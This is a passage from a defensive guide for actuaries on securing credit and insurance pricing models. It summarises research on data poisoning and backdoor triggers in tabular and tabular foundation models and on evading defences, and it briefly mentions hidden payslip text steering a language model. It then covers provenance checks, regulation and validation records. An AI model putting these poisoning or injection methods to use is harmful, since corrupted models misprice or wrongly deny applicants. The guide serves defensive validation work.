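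The team fitted boosted trees and a neural network to each of two public datasets. One had about 13,900 health insurance records, used to predict the cost of claims. The other had 15,420 motor claims, 6% of them fraudulent.

The health models were easy to influence. One record the team added described a smoker with diabetes and heart disease but gave a low claims cost of 12,645. Adding a single copy of this record roughly halved the predicted cost for an identical person. Predictions also fell quickly for 20 other people with the same disease, city and job, while the models' overall error hardly changed.

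The motor fraud models were much harder to attack. It usually took at least 200 copies of a record in a training set of 12,335 before the model classed an identical claim as honest. The most successful pattern included a make of car that appeared only three times in the training data. The neural network classed the copied claim as honest after 40 copies, but it took more than 200 before it reliably did the same for other claims with that pattern. When Kühlem and colleagues varied the added records, even 1,000 of them barely affected the boosted trees. Precision and recall stayed constant throughout, so ordinary validation would not have revealed any of these attempts.

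The researchers suggest that the health data were more vulnerable because some influential fields had rare values that an attacker could use in a pattern. Reducing the number of leaves per tree made the boosted health model more robust, and a much more complex version of the boosted fraud model was far easier to attack, but shrinking the health neural network made no clear difference. The fraud models also flagged 44% of honest claims, which may explain why so many corrupted records were needed to make them accept a suspicious claim.

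The conference abstract gives no numerical results for the other two attacks. Flipping a small fraction of labels could drastically reduce performance, but the team considered the threat low because the obstacles were large compared with the attacker's likely gain. An evasion attack could succeed by changing one or a few fields and required little knowledge of the system.

### Newer attacks on tabular models

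*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tests a simple targeted attack on 30 datasets. The attacker knows what a future application will contain and adds a copy of it, with the wrong outcome, to a training set of at most 2,400 records. The table shows how often this reversed a correct prediction on the credit dataset.

| Model | One copy | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
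| Random forest | 100% | 100% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 20% | 85% |
| TabPFN | 15% | 73% |
| TabICL | 3% | 90% |
| Logistic regression | 3% | 3% |

The forest's result follows from its default settings. Each tree keeps splitting until every leaf contains only one outcome, and random resampling puts each record into about 63% of the trees. In the trees that include the false copy, the applicant falls in the same leaf as the copy, which is enough for a majority. A minimum leaf size of 20 would greatly reduce the copy's influence.

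Random forests cope well with random label errors. When *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped up to 20% of the labels in image data, a random forest lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, while logistic regression lost more. But in a test on fraud data, *A comparative analysis of backdoor and label flipping attacks* found that strategically chosen flips did more harm than random flips or a backdoor. A model's tolerance of careless labelling is therefore little evidence that it will resist a targeted attack.

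In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) report that flipping 5% of labels reduced an insurance fraud model's accuracy by up to 22%. They appear to have flipped the labels before separating the test data, so some of the test labels may also have been wrong. I would not use that figure to estimate a loss.

An attacker who can write to the data can plant a backdoor with only a few records. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, put ten altered records among 2,000. This made one foundation model misclassify 96% of the malicious cases that carried the trigger, and another almost 100%. The data came from computer networks, not finance. The trigger also set some fields to ten standard deviations above the mean, which a basic range check would catch.

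In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) designed less conspicuous triggers and tested them on card payments. With 1% of the training records altered, a boosted tree model classed over 99.9% of triggered payments as fraud. When the trigger was meant to make payments look honest, as a thief would want, the success rate was also above 99%. However, 99.8% of payments in the data were honest anyway, so this second figure means little unless the test included only frauds. The attack assumes that the attacker has full access to the training data.

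### Why deliberate poisoning may be rare

There is very little public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a working credit or insurance model. Swiss Re's example of a disgruntled employee is hypothetical, and the researchers above corrupted their own copies of the data. Kühlem and colleagues judge that outsiders pose a relatively low risk to models a firm uses internally, but note that insiders could attack them comparatively easily.

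Cost is probably one deterrent to corrupting training data with invented policies. Adding k records with outcome y to a group of n records with mean m changes the mean by k(y − m)/(n + k). Suppose a rare vehicle has 21 policies with an average claims cost of £400, and a dishonest broker adds nine invented policies that never claim. The estimate falls by £120, to £280. At £500 each, the nine policies cost £4,500, so the broker needs at least 38 real customers with that vehicle, each saving £120, to recover the money in a year. The broker could lower their premiums more cheaply by misstating where they park.

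The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because a targeted attack leaves the usual metrics almost unchanged. Accidental corruption is a better reason than deliberate attacks to start checking the data, and most of the checks apply to both.

### Recording where the data came from

Each training record should show its source, when it arrived and who has changed its outcome. The firm should keep a copy of the exact data used to train each version of the model, and limit who can edit the data. If it uses a foundation model that reads customers' records as live context, it also needs to log the context for each prediction. Alparslan points out that an attacker could otherwise add a false record, wait for the prediction and then delete the record.

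Actuaries can use these records to compare sources. If 6% of claims are normally marked as fraud, a handler with 200 claims should mark about 12. Marking three or fewer would happen by chance only about once in 500 cases. The handler may receive easier claims, so the next step is for a colleague to review a random sample of that handler's claims.

Checking provenance is also the main protection against a corrupted pre-trained component. A digital signature can confirm that a file came from the supplier unaltered, but not that the supplier's version was uncorrupted.

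### Removing automated quotes before a refit

The insurer should identify automated traffic before fitting the demand model. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the 5,000 automated quotes and wrongly removes 2% of the genuine ones. The remaining data contain 980 sales from 10,300 quotes, a conversion rate of 9.5%. The unnecessary price cut shrinks from £20 to about £2.50.

The filter must not use a sale as evidence that a customer is genuine, because it would then remove real people who decided not to buy, and conversion would look too high. Personal AI agents need separate treatment, since they may request quotes the way a scraper does but represent someone who wants insurance. Counting each person or vehicle once, instead of counting every quote, avoids part of the problem.

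For credit and claims models, the equivalent step is to look for duplicates and impossible combinations of values. In Alparslan's experiments, checking for an exact copy of the application found every false record and flagged only 2% of ordinary cases. An attacker can evade this check by changing one field slightly.

### Robust estimation and its limits

Robust methods are designed to keep unusual records from dominating the fit. One of them, TRIM, fits a regression, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits to those, and repeats. It suits data with roughly symmetric errors, but not individual insurance claims. If 8% of drivers claim £5,000 each and the others claim nothing, discarding the 8% of records with the largest errors removes every claim, so the estimated cost is zero.

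Actuaries can apply the idea more safely to groups of records. If all 5,000 automated quotes arrived on three days of a month, the median of the daily conversion rates would still be close to 10%. Capping large claims also limits the influence of any single record.

An attacker can adapt by making each false record less extreme and adding more of them. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks of this kind that got past existing defences. In some cases, the defended model did worse than an undefended one. Most of the defences also require the firm to specify the share of poisoned records in advance, which it won't know. The paper's proposed method, BayesClean, avoids this by rejecting records according to how uncertain the model's predictions are. It improved on earlier methods when the attack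 was subtle and involved many poisoned records.

### Comparing each refit with the last model

The firm should keep a fixed sample of records whose inputs and outcomes it has verified, and never use it for fitting. After each refit, it should score the sample with the old and new models. If the new model does worse, the new data may be corrupt, or customers may have changed since the firm collected the sample. Verifying a separate sample of new cases each year helps to distinguish these two causes.

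Checking only average performance can miss corrupted training data. In Alparslan's tests, the foundation models' AUC on untargeted cases changed by at most 0.001 when averaged over the datasets, and by no more than about 0.010 on any single dataset. The actuary should also list the individual predictions and relativities that moved most, and trace the largest changes to the records behind them. A trusted sample probably contains no backdoor patterns, so it is also worth scoring a standard customer with each rare occupation, vehicle or loan purpose in turn.

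If the model's results have changed without explanation, the actuary can refit it leaving out the data from one broker, branch or vendor at a time, and see which omission reverses the change. This resembles a defence called "reject on negative impact", which *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes as removing records that make a classifier less accurate.

### Limiting the influence of one source

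The same refits show how much each source can change any parameter. The firm can set a limit, for example that no broker's records may change a relativity by more than 5%, and give less weight to the records of any broker who exceeds it.

Credibility weighting does much of this automatically. The rare vehicle has 30 policies, including the nine invented ones. If its own experience gets a weight of 30/(30 + 200), and the wider vehicle group also costs £400, the estimate falls to £384 instead of £280. The dishonest broker now needs almost 290 customers to recover the cost. However, a vehicle that really is cheaper to insure will also take longer to get its discount.

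An attacker can evade a limit on the change at each refit by spreading the change over several refits. Four successive cuts of 5% compound to a cut of 18.5%, so the firm should also compare the new model with one from at least a year earlier.

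## Recording security and privacy tests in model validation

A validation record should show someone who took no part in the work which attacks the firm tested, what it found and why it accepted the results. European law will soon require such a record for credit scores and for life and health insurance pricing. The rules for a motor tariff are looser and let the firm decide most of what the record contains.

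### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs or performance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the current wording. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, corrupted pre-trained components, evasion and "confidentiality attacks". The article does not define confidentiality attacks, but model extraction, membership inference and attribute inference fit the term. A lender that builds its own credit score is the provider and has these duties.

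Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand, so a lender that runs an attack first and then decides what counts as acceptable has not complied. The Act itself contains no numerical limits.

These duties apply only to uses on the Act's high-risk list, which includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss borderline cases.

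| Model | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Credit score used to decide on a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Model that only sets the interest rate, even from a credit score | No |
| One system that assesses creditworthiness and sets the rate | Yes |
| Tool intended mainly to detect forged payslips | No |
| Underwriting or pricing of life, health, accident or long-term care insurance | Yes |
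| Pricing of life cover that repays a loan | Yes |
| Handling of health insurance claims | No |
| Pricing of motor or home insurance | No |

An insurer that sells personal accident cover with its motor policies should take legal advice on the accident cover. The draft also leaves out software that shows loan applicants how particular answers would affect their chance of approval, as long as it plays no part in the assessment. Such a tool gives an attacker the information needed to evade or copy the lender's model, so the lender should test it however the law classifies it.

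The guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The consultation closed on 23 June 2026, and firms should check the final text when they classify a model. They also need legal advice on whether a plain regression is an "AI system", because lawyers disagree.

In July 2026 the European Union adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk duties for credit, life and health models from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to a model already in service on that date only if the firm later makes significant changes to the model's design. A refit that only updates the coefficients may not count as a significant change, but replacing a scorecard with boosted trees probably would.

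The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. The law presumes that a firm complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has requested and listed for this purpose. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the only such standard published so far covers quality management. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still in development. StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* describes the draft's scope in almost the same words as Article 15, and DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) gives 15 July as the deadline for public comments on it.

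Banks and insurers can meet most of the Act's quality management requirements by following their existing governance rules. Osborne Clarke lists risk management, monitoring after launch and serious incident reporting as exceptions that need their own procedures. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, much longer than most credit models stay in use.

### European guidance on insurance and personal data

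For motor insurers in the EU, the relevant guidance is instead an opinion published in August 2025 by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. It creates no new duties, but in it EIOPA tells supervisors to expect governance in proportion to the risk, including documentation, human oversight and attention to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A supervisor could reasonably ask a motor insurer for the record described below, although no rule prescribes its form.

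Data protection law applies to any model that uses customers' records. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set out when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The probability that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model itself must be insignificant, and so must the probability that someone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the firm or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB names membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction among the attacks a firm should test against.

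"Insignificant" has no numerical threshold. A tariff with 361 parameters fitted to 200,000 policies has a good case for anonymity, but a factor table with a level that contains only one driver does not. If the model contains personal data, sending its file to a reinsurer discloses that data and needs a legal basis. Regulators will judge a claim of anonymity partly on the firm's documentation, and a firm that cannot document its reasons for the claim may be in breach for that alone.

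### American banks and insurers

For 15 years, American banks validated models under SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The two other federal bank regulators issued the same guidance, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

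SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and bought-in models. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance does not specifically address attacks or privacy, but an actuary at a bank can still fit these tests within it, because it treats the quality of a model's inputs as a source of risk and states that validation should identify a model's limitations.

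The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. A bank that uses a language model to read payslips and an ordinary scorecard to assess the result therefore has guidance only for the scorecard. The Federal Reserve leaves the language model to the bank's own governance, so the bank should record who is responsible for testing whether hidden text in a payslip can alter the income figure.

SR 26-2 does not apply to insurers, which the states regulate. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and by the end of 2025 about half the states had issued it. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for AI systems that support regulated decisions, including motor pricing. The programme should cover validation and retesting, suppliers, and protection against unauthorised access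 to the models.

The NAIC has also drafted an evaluation tool for examiners, with four sets of questions on how much the insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk models, and the data behind them. Twelve states agreed to pilot the tool during 2026. The questions may change during the pilot, so an insurer should ask its home regulator for the current version before preparing answers.

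### UK supervisors

The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has set expectations for model risk management since May 2024, but only for banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. It does not cover insurers' tariffs. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If some customers misstate where they park and an insurer responds by overcharging honest garage owners, it could have to justify that under this duty. The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI discusses membership inference and related attacks.

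### What actuarial standards require

Professional standards bind actuaries personally. Both of the main modelling standards require actuaries to understand and report a model's weaknesses, though neither names the attacks in this guide.

In the United States, Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 56 requires an actuary to understand a model's important dependencies and sensitivities, and any known limitation with material consequences. A tariff has such a limitation if 5% of policyholders misstate where they park. An actuary who relies on someone else's model and can learn little about how it works must disclose the extent of that reliance. The actuary should also make a reasonable attempt to understand the model's intended purpose, general operation, main sensitivities, strengths and limitations. ASOP No. 23, on data quality, requires actuaries to review the data where practical, but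 not to audit it. Such a review might reveal impossible ages or duplicate policies, but probably not a targeted poisoning attack.

The UK's equivalent is the Financial Reporting Council's TAS 100. It requires models used in technical actuarial work to be fit for purpose and adequately tested and documented, and actuaries to explain material limitations to the people who use the work.

A useful disclosure states how large the problem is and what the actuary did not check. For example, "The model may be vulnerable to manipulation" is too vague to help a pricing committee. A better disclosure would be "About a fifth of the drivers who declare a garage do not have one, which costs £650,000 a year, and we have not checked declared mileage."

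### Where the actuary should hand over

Actuaries are the right people to estimate losses, agree with underwriters on which fields an applicant can misstate, and judge whether a defence costs more than it saves. They can also run membership and copying tests offline, since these mainly require refitting models. Other parts of the work need people with different skills or authority.

The security team should approve and supervise any test on a live system. Thousands of automated quotes can slow a website or trigger an alarm, and testing a comparison site or a vendor's system without permission may breach a contract or criminal law. Security staff are also responsible for request limits, logins and detecting automated traffic. They should decide whether a broker portal is safe, because an actuary's report that six test applications revealed no personal data does not show that the portal would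 withstand an intruder.

The privacy officer decides whether a model contains personal data and how much leakage is acceptable. The actuary supplies the evidence, such as the results of a membership test.

Some findings need action before the validation report is finished. If a test application returns another person's licence number, the tester should stop and tell the privacy officer the same day. Under EU and UK law, a firm must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The tester should keep only the evidence that the privacy officer asks for, and should not paste the licence number into the report. If a sample check suggests that a particular customer lied, the tester should refer the case to the fraud team and include only the number of such cases in the validation record.

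### A record for one motor tariff

The imaginary group has 200,000 motor policies and £100 million of annual premium. Before testing began, its pricing committee agreed the limits below and wrote down its reasons. A validator from outside the pricing team then ran the tests. The top of the record lists the version of the tariff, the data used to fit it, the fields that count as mutable and the access each simulated attacker had.

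| Threat | Test | Limit set beforehand | Result | Decision | Owner | Retest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote tool reveals personal data | One test application on each of six routes | Nothing personal that the tester did not enter | Nothing found | Pass | Head of security | A route, login system or pre-fill supplier changes |
| Drivers misstate parking | Check of 500 random garage declarations | £500,000 a year at the top of the 95% interval | £650,000 (£540,000 to £770,000) | **Fail** | Pricing actuary | Six months after the remedy, then yearly |
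| A competitor copies the tariff | Surrogate fitted to 20,000 quotes | Improves the competitor's own estimate by 3 percentage points | 2 points (average error falls from 6% to 4%) | Pass; keep request limits | Pricing actuary | The group adds a sales channel or shows more price detail |
| Someone learns who is in the claims data | Shadow-model attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 outsiders | A flag multiplies the odds by 3 | 1.6 (16 members and 10 outsiders flagged) | Pass for internal use | Privacy officer | The model type changes, or the file is about to leave the firm |
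| A rare vehicle exposes one driver's claim | Effect of a £5,000 claim on the driver's own predicted cost | £50 | £21, with credibility weighting | Pass | Pricing actuary | A refit adds a small level or changes the weighting |
| One broker's data distort a relativity | Refit without each broker in turn | 5% change | 3% | Pass | Data manager | Every refit |
| A former employee takes the factor table | None | None | Unknown | Refer to security | Head of security | Security reports back |

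The last row belongs in the record even though it contains no result, because without it a reader could assume that the group had considered insiders and found no problem.

These limits are matters of judgement. The £500,000 is 0.5% of premium, the largest loss the committee was willing to tolerate from a single field. It is important that the committee chose the limit before the test and said how to treat sampling error. Suppose the validator had checked only 100 garage declarations and found 12 false ones. With 50,000 declarations in the portfolio and an average underpayment of £65, the estimated loss would be £390,000, which is below the limit, but the upper end of the 95% interval would be about £640,000. The test would therefore fail under the committee's rule, and the sensible response would be to check more declarations before changing anything.

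The membership ratio of 1.6 is imprecise because the test flagged only 16 members and 10 outsiders. It is also an average over all policyholders, which could hide a higher risk for those with rare vehicles, so they have a separate row. The pass covers internal use only, because the group could not recall a file after sending it out.

The finished record is useful to attackers because it shows which false answer saves the most money and which checks the insurer does not make. The group should restrict access to the full version and give wider audiences a summary that omits the details of successful attacks.

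### The failed test and what the group did

Of the 500 drivers whose garage declarations the validator checked, 100 had no garage. At that rate, about 10,000 of the 50,000 drivers who declared a garage were underpaying by £65 each. The committee kept the tariff in use while it looked for a remedy, because withdrawing the tariff would have cost more than a few months of underpayment, and it recorded that reason.

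The insurer rejected a cap of 1.05 on the parking relativity because honest garage owners would have paid about 6% too much. It then compared asking everyone for a photograph of the garage with asking only some. A property database costing £50,000 a year showed no garage at 12,000 of the 50,000 addresses. These included the addresses for about 8,000 of the 10,000 false declarations, and those of 4,000 honest drivers whose homes the database described wrongly.

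| | Ask all 50,000 | Ask the 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Property data | None | £50,000 |
| Reviewing photographs at £5 each | £250,000 | £60,000 |
| Honest customers who leave (5%), at £50 margin | £100,000 | £10,000 |
| Total cost | £350,000 | £120,000 |
| False declarations corrected, if one in eight liars sends a false photograph | 8,750 | 7,000 |

Asking everyone would have corrected another 1,750 declarations, worth at most £114,000 a year, for an extra £230,000. The committee chose the targeted check.

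The gain from that check depends on how the 7,000 drivers respond. If they all stay and pay the right price, the group collects another £455,000 a year. The group gains less from each driver who leaves, but it still gains, because it was losing about £15 on that policy at £65 below the right price. If half of them leave, the total gain is £280,000, more than double the cost.

Six months later, the validator checked 500 garage declarations made under the new rule and found 35 false ones, or 7%. About 43,000 drivers will still declare a garage once every policy has renewed under that rule. At a 7% false rate, the total underpayment would be about £196,000 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly £140,000 to £270,000. The whole interval is below the limit, so the test passed.

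The validator also repeated the search for the false answer that would save a driver the most money for the least effort. This was now understating annual mileage, which saves 10% by getting the driver the low-mileage relativity of 0.90. The group added mileage to the record as a new threat, with a limit and an owner, and scheduled a sample check against the odometer readings from annual vehicle inspections.

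### Questions for vendors

Many firms cannot inspect the models they buy. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its code and data, but still expects a bank to validate the product and monitor its results. A vendor can answer the following questions with evidence that does not reveal how the model works.

- Which attacks did you test, on which version and on what date? Which methods did you use, how many queries did you allow, and what limits had you set beforehand?
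- Which inputs did you assume an applicant could change or misstate?
- What does the system return besides the score, and who else can query the same model?
- Do you use our customers' records to train models for other clients?
- In a membership attack, what share of real members did you identify at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and what was the result for the most exposed records?
- If you claim differential privacy, what are ε and δ, does the guarantee cover a person or a row, and what is the total over all releases?
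- Does the file you deliver contain training records, or counts of them?
- Who can change the training data or code, and where did any pre-trained components come from?
- How soon will you tell us about a security incident, a retrained model or an attack on another client?
- May we run our own tests on a separate copy of the system, and will you put that in the contract?

A vendor may answer by naming a standard, such as ETSI's European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The buyer can then ask who assessed the vendor against it and which requirements the vendor did not meet. A certificate for general office security is little evidence of whether applicants can manipulate the vendor's score.

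From December 2027, the AI Act will entitle some buyers to information from their suppliers. A bank that uses a vendor's credit score must receive instructions that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the vendor tested, and any known circumstances that could reduce them. If the bank builds its own high-risk system around a bought component, it becomes the provider, and the supplier must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give. Under the July 2026 amendments, suppliers that breach this duty can be fined, although suppliers of free, open-source components are generally exempt. A motor insurer has none of these rights under the Act and must negotiate for them.

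If a vendor will not answer questions about a threat, the firm should record the result as "unknown", not "pass". The firm can still verify applicants' answers, limit its own customers' queries and, with the vendor's permission, test the outputs it receives. It cannot tell from those outputs whether the vendor uses the firm's policyholder data to train a competitor's model. If the vendor also refuses a contract term forbidding this, the firm should not send the vendor identifiable claims records.
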